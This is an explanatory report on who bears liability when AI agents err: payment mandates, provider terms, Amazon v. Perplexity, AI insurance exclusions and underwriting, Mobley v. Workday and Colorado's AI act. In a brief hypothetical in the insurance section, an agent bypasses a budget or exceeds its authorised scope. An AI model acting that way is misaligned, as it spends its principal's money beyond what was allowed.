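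The merchant is the seller of record, so it handles returns and is responsible for disputed charges, as it would be for an order on its own website. The token is simpler than a pair of mandates and prevents overcharging just as well. It would probably be weaker evidence in a dispute about what the user asked for, because it mainly records how much the merchant was allowed to charge.

Both protocols can therefore stop an agent from making a purchase that exceeds a limit, but they don't change who pays when a purchase within the limits is wrong.

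### Whether the agent has to be loyal

A human agent owes her principal loyalty. If she were buying fans for the chain, she couldn't secretly take a commission from the merchant and choose its fans for that reason. The research project Loyal Agents looked for promises of similar loyalty in the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of 19 April 2026.

The project sorted terms into four classes. Terms in the first class expressly deny that the provider is the user's agent. Those in the second don't deny it, but they shift the risks of relying on outputs and taking actions to the user, and the provider accepts no duty of loyalty. Those in the third have neither kind of clause. In the fourth, the provider accepts defined duties, such as disclosing conflicts of interest or asking before acting. The terms of all four products fell into the second class, and paying for a subscription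 made no material difference.

OpenAI's services agreement for business customers describes OpenAI and the customer as independent contractors and not agents, and xAI's enterprise terms are similar. These clauses don't necessarily settle whether the provider is the customer's agent. Courts usually look at what the parties do as well as the label they choose, and a provider that picks products for people and spends their money is acting much like an agent.

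The survey covers the terms of general AI products and does not show whether any of the four favours merchants that pay its provider. A company that builds a shopping agent on one of these models can promise loyalty to its own customers without the provider's help, but it would take on a liability that it mostly couldn't pass back to the provider.

### Ordering 1,000 fans instead of ten

Suppose the purchasing agent misreads the manager's message and orders 1,000 fans, so the bill is $40,000 instead of $400. The order is still within the manager's only limit, because each fan costs less than $50.

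**The payment rules.** Under AP2, the result depends on what the manager approved:

| What the manager approved | Does the order go through? |
|---|---|
| A limit of $50 per fan | Yes |
| A limit of $50 per fan and $500 in total | No, the wallet must reject it |
| A quantity limit that the agent wrongly drafted as 1,000 | Yes |
| The finished checkout, without noticing the quantity | Yes |

According to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, an open Payment Mandate can carry a budget, a range of amounts and a list of allowed payees, so the manager could have set a total. If he set one and the wallet exceeded it, the chain would have a good argument against the wallet, although AP2 doesn't provide a remedy.

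Once the payment has gone through, the card rules probably won't help the chain. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but the limit doesn't cover use by someone with the cardholder's actual or apparent authority. The chain gave its agent the card and told it to buy fans. Cardholders can also dispute goods that never arrived or didn't match their description, but these fans arrived and match the order exactly. The mandate is the merchant's best evidence that the agent had permission.

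If the merchant lets business customers return unopened goods within 30 days for a 15% fee, the chain can keep ten fans and return 990, at a cost of $5,940 plus freight. If the merchant refuses returns, the chain has to plead mistake. This is hard because the merchant would have no reason to find an order for 1,000 fans odd when it came from a chain of hardware shops, though it might well question the same order from a dentist.

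Consumers have more protection. In the European Union, they can return most goods they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason. The American electronic-transactions statute lets an individual undo an error she makes while dealing with a seller's automated system, if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it and she acts promptly. That right covers the individual's own errors, so it may not apply to errors her AI agent makes.

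**The agent supplier's terms.** Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) lists incorrect orders to suppliers among the harms that the customer bears under standard contracts. Even if the chain proved that the agent's supplier was at fault, a typical cap would limit the customer's recovery to a year's fees. At $200 a month, that is $2,400, less than half of the return fee. A user of the free version of Gemini could recover at most $200 from Google under the general terms that Loyal Agents surveyed.

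So the chain most likely bears the whole loss. The manager could have prevented it by typing a total budget, which takes a few seconds, but every manager at every customer would have to remember to do so. The agent's supplier is the least-cost avoider for this kind of error because it could require a total budget before its agent can spend anything, though its contract gives it little reason to add that requirement.

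The chain's agent could also write to the merchant and ask for an exception. Writing such a complaint used to take effort, which signaled that the customer was serious. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, a post about consumer contracts, Hoffman expects firms to pay less attention to well-written letters once AI makes them easy to write. He predicts that firms will keep the grounds for refusal vague, add strict deadlines and paperwork, and answer customers' bots with their own. If he is right, a buyer with a good agent will miss fewer deadlines but won't necessarily win more arguments. His evidence is mostly news reports about landlords and insurers, so applying his prediction to merchants is still a guess.

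### Amazon v. Perplexity

Unlike the merchant in the example, which welcomed the purchasing agent, Amazon has tried to keep some agents out. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, find products and buy them.

Amazon told Perplexity that agents in its store had to act openly and that Comet's agent was not allowed there. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

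Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, so a customer who may buy a fan on Amazon may also send software to buy it. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept that some will refuse to take part.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon and barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from password-protected parts of Amazon's systems. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused her order about a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

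Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the appeals court's reasoning, which depends on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions such as where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the help of a tool. It added that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Under the same reasoning, a company whose own servers logged in to Amazon might lose.

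The ruling does not change contract law. A footnote quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, on Eric Goldman's blog, confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. LinkedIn set a precedent for relying on a contract instead. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the same hacking statute but later won on its user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

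On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a lot if it concerns which computers contacted Amazon, because the ruling rests on that point. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new filing as based on contract law.

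Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

### Can the terms keep an agent out?

Amazon's contract claim has two weak points. First, Perplexity isn't bound by the Conditions of Use just because Amazon's customers accepted them. Amazon could sue those customers, which would hurt its business, or argue that Perplexity induced them to break their promises. Second, the wording may not cover shopping assistants. The conditions quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* ban "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools".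 An assistant that buys a fan gathers data along the way, but that isn't its main purpose. Amazon can fix this by writing a clearer ban.

Amazon may not need to win in court, because it can block an agent it recognises, as it did with Muse. This is why Amazon and Perplexity fought over the user-agent string, the line of text with which a browser identifies itself to a website. Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself, and Perplexity refused because Amazon could then block it. Requiring agents to identify themselves seems reasonable for preventing fraud and tracing mistakes, but a developer has little reason to comply if the platform can exclude its agent for any reason, including that the platform has its own shopping assistant, as Amazon does with Rufus.

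### Private regulation, or cheaper contracting

FBT Gibbons argues that platform terms amount to private regulation. The platform writes them alone, usually refuses to negotiate and can change them at any time. A small merchant that depends on Amazon for most of its sales can't realistically leave. Courts tend to assume that a business can look after itself, so the merchant gets less protection than a consumer might. The indemnity in the terms could require the merchant to pay for harm caused by an agent that somebody else built and controls.

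Platforms reply that they are exercising ordinary property and contract rights over shops they built. Another argument in their favor is that common rules lower contracting costs. If 500 merchants each negotiated with 20 agent companies, they would need 10,000 agreements, but only 520 if each firm signed up once to a common set of rules. The first version of AP2 warns that without a shared standard, merchants would have to support many incompatible payment systems, which would hurt small merchants most.

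This is a good argument for common terms but a weaker one for letting a single platform write them. Any firm can adopt AP2, which is an open standard, whereas only Amazon can change Amazon's conditions. Platforms still keep some discretion under an open standard. AP2's designers expected merchants and wallets to keep their own lists of approved agents in the short term, and a firm that controls a popular list could refuse a competitor as Amazon did.

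The European Union lets platforms write their own terms but restricts how they use them. According to FBT Gibbons, the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation requires platforms to give at least 15 days' notice before changing their terms and 30 days' notice, with reasons, before ending service to a business. Changes made without the required notice are void. The United States has no general equivalent. The regulation would help a merchant selling through a platform, but not necessarily a shopper who wants to send her own agent there.

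### Who should decide whether a customer may use an agent

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) treat this as a question of residual control. They model a user, an agent company and a platform that each invest before they know how they will divide the gains.

As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose a new feature that lets agents reorder stock inside a marketplace account would create gains of $9 million and cost the agent company $4 million to build. If the platform can veto the feature, then the platform, the users and the agent company all have to agree. With equal bargaining power, each gets $3 million, so the agent company would lose $1 million and doesn't build it. If users have a right to delegate, the platform's consent isn't needed. The users and the agent company then get $4.5 million each, which covers the agent company's cost, and it builds the feature.

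But if the feature also causes $6 million of fraud and privacy losses for other people, the agent company still profits while everyone together is $1 million worse off. Zhang and Xu therefore prefer a conditional right. A platform could not refuse an agent just for being automated if the agent met a standard for security, user authorisation and record-keeping, but it could refuse any agent that did not.

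This would also give Perplexity a reason to identify Comet, because Comet would then get access instead of being blocked. Choosing who sets the standard is difficult, because platforms could set one that competitors can't meet. Zhang and Xu's simulations illustrate the incentives but don't estimate the effects in any real dispute, so they can't show how strict the standard should be.

### Agreements between the agents' owners

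Firms that trade regularly can agree on their own safeguards without waiting for a certification scheme. The shop chain and its usual supplier could agree that orders above $2,000, or more than five times the average order, need approval from a named person at each firm. They could also require both agents to keep logs, and could agree on who pays if either skips a check.

The electronic-transactions statute strengthens an agreement to use a procedure for detecting errors. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of an erroneous message that the other would have caught by following it too. Suppose the chain's agent followed the procedure but the supplier's sales agent skipped the confirmation on an order for 1,000 fans. The chain might then be able to cancel the order, but a court would first have to accept that an agent's wrong number is an error in the transmission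 between the parties, which is what the rule covers.

Blycha and colleagues propose a much more ambitious system. They point out that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission but not who is legally responsible for it. A registry would link each agent to an identified person or company. Each agent would carry its legal agreements in a form that software can read, and the system would check every action against them beforehand. If both owners used the system, the purchasing agent could learn that the merchant's terms forbade automated orders before it tried to place one.

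The registry would help a customer work out whom to sue, and blocking a forbidden purchase is better than arguing about it afterwards. But the system would still need people to write sensible limits and software to interpret words such as "reputable merchant", and it wouldn't cover agents whose owners hadn't joined. Blycha and colleagues list empirical testing among their open questions.

None of this helps much with a one-off purchase from a stranger. Nobody will negotiate a contract to buy ten desk fans, so the result depends on the defaults the agent's supplier chose. A default requiring a total budget would have stopped the $40,000 order, even if the manager had never heard of a mandate.

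## Insurance exclusions and the worth of an indemnity

Many firms that sell AI agents own little besides their code. A customer that gets a $10 million indemnity from one of them is relying mainly on the vendor's insurer, which can change the vendor's cover at each annual renewal. In 2026, insurers in the United States began adding generative AI exclusions to ordinary business policies. A vendor can therefore lose the insurance behind its indemnity without the customer knowing.

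### What the standard exclusion removes

Most American businesses have commercial general liability insurance, which covers claims for injury, property damage and some other wrongs such as defamation. Older policies didn't mention AI, so they often covered AI losses by default, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this to "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers found that their standard policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

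The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the forms that most general liability insurers use. Its optional AI exclusions became available in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) if they arise out of generative AI. Two other forms remove only some of this cover.

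Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". An insurer might argue that this definition covers even a credit model that returns a single number, because the number is a response.

The phrase "arising out of" may matter more. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it, yet could still find a later claim excluded. In the drain cleaner case, the shop chain's insurer could say that the burned hand arose out of the purchasing agent's order. The chain would reply that it arose out of a caustic liquid that nobody checked before shelving. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) notes that courts traditionally interpret exclusions narrowly,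 in favour of the policyholder. But these clauses still had no leading case in July, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

The ISO forms make little difference to coverage for purely financial losses, because general liability policies seldom cover those anyway. To cover losses from a purchasing agent's bad order, the software firm would need technology errors and omissions insurance. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* warns that these policies often exclude losses from hallucinations. The customer's own policy of this type probably won't help, since it covers firms that provide technology rather than firms that use another company's technology.

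### How widely insurers use it

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions up to the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). There had been none in mid-2025. Rosanes also reports that by April 2026, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had each filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents.

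That headline goes further than the evidence, because the 2,369 records are filings, not policies. An insurer that files for three kinds of policy in each of 49 states could create 147 records, so sixteen such insurers could account for nearly all of the total. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Ropes & Gray reports that several insurers have no current plans to use the exclusions they have filed. A filing still lets an insurer add the exclusion at a later renewal, when the customer may have little time to find other cover.

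### A $10 million indemnity before and after renewal

Suppose a vendor with $3 million in assets sells the shop chain an AI system that writes storage instructions for its warehouses. The vendor promises to indemnify the chain against third-party claims up to $10 million, and has a general liability policy that covers this promise in full. Staff follow the system's instructions to store two chemicals together, and the chemicals react and start a fire. The fire spreads to neighbouring buildings, and their owners win $10 million from the chain.

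Under the original policy, the insurer pays the $10 million. But if the vendor renewed its policy with CG 40 47 before the fire and the exclusion applies, the insurer owes nothing. The vendor still owes $10 million but has only $3 million, so the chain can collect at most $3 million.

The chain will probably collect less, because the vendor has other creditors. Suppose a bank has first claim on $1 million of the vendor's $3 million in assets. That leaves $2 million for unsecured creditors, who are owed $12 million, including $10 million owed to the chain and $2 million owed to suppliers. Each gets about 17 cents on the dollar, so the chain collects about $1.7 million. It would collect even less if the vendor's software sold for less than its stated value.

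If the chain's own liability policy has no AI exclusion, its insurer may pay the neighbours. If the policy has one, the chain has to pay more than $8 million itself. If it can't, the neighbours go partly unpaid because of exclusions they had no chance to negotiate.

The usual contract safeguards may not help. A clause that requires the vendor to hold $10 million of general liability insurance may still allow an AI exclusion. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns builders that the new form can affect whether they comply with their contracts. Honigman adds that a certificate of insurance is not enough unless the customer confirms that the policy covers AI claims. Naming the chain as an "additional insured" on the vendor's policy gives the chain no more cover than the policy contains.

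The chain should therefore read the policy itself and require AI cover by name. It should also require notice before any AI exclusion takes effect, and the right to stop using the system if the vendor can't replace the cover. Notice matters because general liability policies usually cover damage that happens while they are in force, so a three-year indemnity signed in 2025 also depends on the policies of 2026 and 2027.

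### Specialist AI cover in 2026

The vendor could try to buy the missing cover separately. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* offers up to $25 million in total per customer and up to $5 million per model, underwritten at Lloyd's of London. It covers claims over AI errors, mistakes by AI agents and property damage. With the maximum cover for its storage model, the vendor could pay at most $8 million after the fire, $5 million from the insurer and $3 million of its own. If the same instructions caused fires at ten customers, they would presumably have to share the $5 million.

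Other policies differ in who can buy them and what they cover:

- Testudo, also at Lloyd's, planned to cover injuries, property damage and financial losses caused by AI outputs. But Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that it would not yet insure AI developers or vendors, so the chain might qualify but not its vendor.
- Cowbell will sell a policy to small American firms from 1 January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it may pay for the firm's own losses as well as claims by others, including money that an agent spends without approval.
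- CFC has added express AI cover to its intellectual property policy, as McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, reports.

Cowbell's policy covers an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authorised scope or failing to stay within established controls. If the shop chain's manager had set a $500 budget for the desk fans and the agent had bypassed it, that would probably count as an incident. But the manager set no budget, so the chain would have to argue that ordering 1,000 fans was an inaccurate output. Such a policy gives firms a reason to set limits for their agents.

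*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy will be "non-admitted". State regulators don't approve the terms of such policies in the usual way, and state guarantee funds generally don't pay if the insurer fails. A customer relying on a vendor's non-admitted policy has to consider the insurer's solvency as well as the vendor's.

Advertisements for AI cover are a poor guide to what a policy pays for. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It counts a threat as covered if public materials name it, and treats the result as an upper bound because policy wording can be narrower. In one of Armilla's own examples, the policy pays when a purchasing agent falls below an agreed level of order accuracy and sends orders to the wrong suppliers. If that level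 were 99%, an agent that made one disastrous order in 10,000 would still meet it, so the buyer should ask whether a single error is covered.

### What insurers test before they sell

Insurers differ a lot in how closely they examine a system. Armilla prices cover from a technical review of each system. Klaimee, a start-up, scans public data about an agent, asks 30 questions about its governance and sends it more than 100 test inputs, all within 24 hours. Testudo advertised that it would not use "invasive, time-consuming audits".

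The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links insurance to a certificate called AIUC-1. To qualify, the voice company ElevenLabs put its agents through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. Even if an agent passed all 417 tests in a category, its true failure rate on similar inputs could be as high as 0.7%, by the same calculation used for the bank's loan decisions. The tests are still useful for comparing agents.

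In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser worries about AIUC's incentives. The company writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses the auditor. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC itself. That is a good answer if AIUC bears a large share of the losses, but a serious loss could take years to appear, while certificates bring in customers immediately.

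### Pricing an agent from its records

A test before sale shows how an agent behaves on test inputs. An insurer could also use the agent's trace, the record of its messages and of the tools it used on real work. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a method for this called trace-economic underwriting. It has three steps:

1. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment.
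2. It scores each action for how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. Irreversibility multiplies the other scores, so an action that only reads data gets a score of zero.
3. It combines the scores with the customer's assets and the policy terms to estimate the expected claim.

In simplified form, the expected claim is p × v × (1 − r) × (S − D), up to the policy limit, where p is the probability of a loss, v is an attribution score, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible the customer pays first, and r is the share of the remaining loss that the customer also bears. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of deleting a database worth $210,000. With v at 0.8, r at 10% and a $10,000 deductible, the expected claim is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $200,000, or $1,440. If the same agent took the same actions on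 a test database worth $5,000, the expected claim would be zero because the loss would be below the deductible. An insurer that sets premiums only by AI model would charge the same in both cases.

No insurer has published a history of settled claims for AI agents, so Xu and colleagues built a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 episodes. Pricing by product alone missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while trace pricing missed it by $569. But the comparison favours trace pricing, because the "true" losses come from the method's own rules. An expert who reviewed 300 of the loss labels accepted 295 unchanged, though Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the labels but not the dollar amounts.

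The study also used 1,000 real traces from coding agents. With these traces, accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses, which fell only when a high-risk trace led to a review or another safeguard before the agent acted. This cut the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes by 72%. The method reviewed 18.8% of episodes, compared with 51.3% for an AI panel that achieved the same reduction. The 72% was calculated from an assumption about how much loss each review prevents, so it needs testing on agents at work.

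A premium only changes who pays for a loss, whereas a condition that stops a dangerous action changes how the AI is used. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a start-up, Harbor, that wants to combine the two by monitoring a company's agents, blocking bad actions and insuring the remaining risk.

Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined role and bounded permissions, since an insurer can't compare the histories of agents that might do anything. The insurer also needs the agents' traces, but some deployers keep no logs, and others may not want to show an insurer their customers' data.

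### When insurers can regulate AI

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". But insurance also creates moral hazard, because an insured firm has less to lose from carelessness.

Suppose a monthly safety test costs the vendor $40,000 a year and prevents $100,000 of expected losses. If the vendor bears those losses itself, it will run the test. If it has full insurance at a fixed premium, it saves $40,000 by skipping the test. The insurer could restore the incentive by cutting the premium by $60,000 for vendors that run the test. The vendor would then be $20,000 better off, and the insurer would also gain if it could verify the tests for less than $40,000.

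In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sets two conditions for insurance to reduce harm overall. First, firms must have been taking too little care beforehand, for a reason an insurer can correct, such as overconfidence about rare disasters. Second, the insurer's efforts to reduce risk, which include inspections, deductibles, safety requirements and refusing to insure, must outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. Whether they do depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and how the insurance market works.

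Trout, who works at AIUC, thinks insurance can do less to encourage care over small losses and product accidents, because market forces already do so. A shop chain that receives 990 unwanted fans can choose another agent next year. He thinks insurance can do more to prevent catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers, like the warehouse's neighbours but on a much larger scale. He recommends that the law require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably with one specialised insurer or a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns.

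Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without legislation. His argument therefore gives little reason to hope that ordinary vendors' policies will regulate AI by themselves, although some insurers' tests may help.

### Little data, lenient rivals and shared models

Insurers price car insurance using millions of past claims. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, doubt that this approach can keep up with AI agents, because the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows 64-fold in two years, so claims from two years ago involve very different agents. Trout and colleagues propose using performance tests as a partial substitute for claims data and having insurers share incident records.

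Competition may discourage the inspections that regulation by insurance depends on. An insurer that skips them can offer a lower price and a quicker sale, and because serious losses are rare, it may look as profitable as one that inspects for years. Trout cites past cases of insurers underpricing risk to gain market share. Shared standards could help, and they have a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. But a common standard works only if insurers refuse customers that fail it or charge them more.

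Correlated losses are a harder problem. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders on the same model, each with an expected loss of $1,000 in a normal year. Once in a hundred years, on average, a faulty update costs each of them $100,000. The average annual cost is about $2,000 per policy, so a premium of $2,500 looks profitable. But premiums total $25 million a year, and the faulty update produces $1 billion in claims. Selling more policies on the same model makes the shortfall larger.

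Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers for now. This exclusion protects the insurer's ability to pay other claims, but deployers would bear most of the loss because providers usually cap their liability. Proposals for covering the largest catastrophes include a mutual insurer for model developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. Vendors and their customers can't create any of these in a contract between themselves.

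## Hiring software and the law that voids some indemnities

An indemnity usually fails because the firm that gave it can't pay. From 1 January 2027, Colorado's new AI act will void some indemnities for discrimination claims, whether or not the firm can pay.

Suppose the shop chain rents software that ranks applicants for its warehouse jobs. The chain is the deployer and the software firm is the provider, and their contract probably settles which of them pays if a rejected applicant wins a discrimination claim. The applicant never sees that contract and may not know that software ranked her. Since a case in California, lawyers drafting such contracts can no longer safely assume that she would sue only the chain.

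### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. His allegations appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that every application failed. One was for a job at Hewlett Packard that matched the contract work he was already doing there. He sent another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no person had read it.

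Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. He relies on disparate impact, the theory that a hiring practice is unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without good reason, even if no one intended to discriminate. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his separate claim of intentional discrimination because he had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

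Federal discrimination laws mainly bind employers, and Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, meaning a person or firm that acts on its behalf. Lin ruled that a firm can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves. Rejecting applicants is such a function, and she saw no legal difference between an agent that uses staff to do it and one that uses software.

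Her ruling doesn't cover every software company. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, recommend some applicants and reject others.

Lin's best argument was a hypothetical she put to Workday's lawyer. A vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers use it without knowing about the filter. If the vendor were exempt, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because, as the lawyer acknowledged, an employer would have to know about the filter to be liable.

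In June 2026 she applied similar reasoning to California's discrimination law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she held that Workday's liability as an agent comes from its own conduct and doesn't depend on whether its customers are liable.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin let other applicants join the age discrimination claim. The group, called a collective, consists of people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday speculated that the collective could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying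 notice."

The standard at that stage is low, and Mobley only had to make a plausible case that one policy affected everyone in the group. Lin accepted the use of Workday's recommendation system as that policy. Workday denied that it recommends or screens out anyone, but Lin pointed to the company's own description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

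Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims at all. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. But two federal appeals courts elsewhere have agreed with Workday's reading, HR Dive reports, so the age claim could still fail on appeal. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports that Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately.

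More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break it up and to reject separate nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they ..." (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It says two different companies built the disputed features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

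The argument about configuration is serious because the same software may have had no effect on applicants to an employer that ignores the scores, and a large effect on applicants to one that never interviews anyone marked "low". If Lin accepts this argument and breaks up the collective, each applicant would have to sue alone, and few would think one lost job worth a federal lawsuit. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

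### How the contract affects the applicant's evidence

To prove disparate impact, the applicants need to know how the software scored different groups. They asked Workday for its bias tests and its customers' applicant data, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied both requests in May 2026.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* gives Beeler's reasons. The bias tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicant data was outside Workday's control because its standard contract allows it to disclose a customer's data under a court order but gives it no right to obtain that data on demand. Meanwhile, some employers that received subpoenas had told the applicants to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone involved to resolve the matter among themselves.

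The contract therefore helped to keep the evidence from applicants, none of whom had signed it. It probably had an innocent purpose, since employers don't want a software company to use their applicants' files freely. Beeler did order Workday to produce workforce reports it had prepared for the government, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

The ruling also creates a problem for employers. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025) advises them to ask vendors for bias-testing documents and contractual assurances. But a vendor that shares its test results with customers as a selling point may find it harder to claim that the tests were only for legal advice, so its lawyers may tell it to share nothing, even if the customer has an audit right.

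### Contracts written for one defendant

When applicants could sue only the employer, the contract mostly had to settle how much the employer could recover from the provider, and a liability cap usually kept that amount small. Lin's ruling lets the applicant sue the provider directly, and the cap doesn't apply to the applicant's claim.

The provider will then seek indemnity from its customers. Suppose it settles with 15,000 applicants for $30 million, or $2,000 each, and every employer has promised to indemnify it for claims arising from that employer's use of the software. An employer that rejected 300 of these applicants could receive a $600,000 bill for a lawsuit it took no part in. It would certainly dispute the figure. Some of the 300 will have applied to dozens of other employers too, and a contract written for one applicant and one employer will have no rule for dividing an applicant's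 $2,000 among those employers.

An indemnity may not apply if the employer promised to pay only for claims arising from its own violation of employment law, because California's rule of direct liability could make the provider liable even when the employer has committed no violation. The provider would then bear the whole settlement. A provider with as many customers as Workday, which says 11,500 organisations use its software, could owe far more than any one customer's fees.

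Both firms now have a reason to rewrite these clauses, and the stronger one will probably try to shift the entire loss to the other. Colorado has limited firms' ability to do this.

### Section 1707 of Colorado's act

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Section 6-1-1707 deals with claims under the state's existing discrimination laws when software materially influenced the decision, for example by scoring or ranking an applicant. The bill excludes ordinary spreadsheets, much as in Lin's example. It doesn't create a new right for individuals to sue.

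Either the provider or the deployer can be liable, and the court divides liability between them by relative fault. The provider is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. This list makes it hard for a provider to avoid liability through fine print. For example, Workday's website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", so a warning in a manual against automatic rejection would not be enough to exclude that use.

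Subsection (7)(a) contains the rule on indemnities. A contract term is void if it indemnifies, defends or holds harmless a firm against liability under this section for the firm's own acts or omissions. The rule also covers a term that merely has that effect. There are two important limits:

- Under (7)(b), a provider can still take an indemnity for a use that it did not intend, market or contract for, provided it has met its documentation duties.
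- Under (7)(d), anyone may still buy insurance and claim on it.

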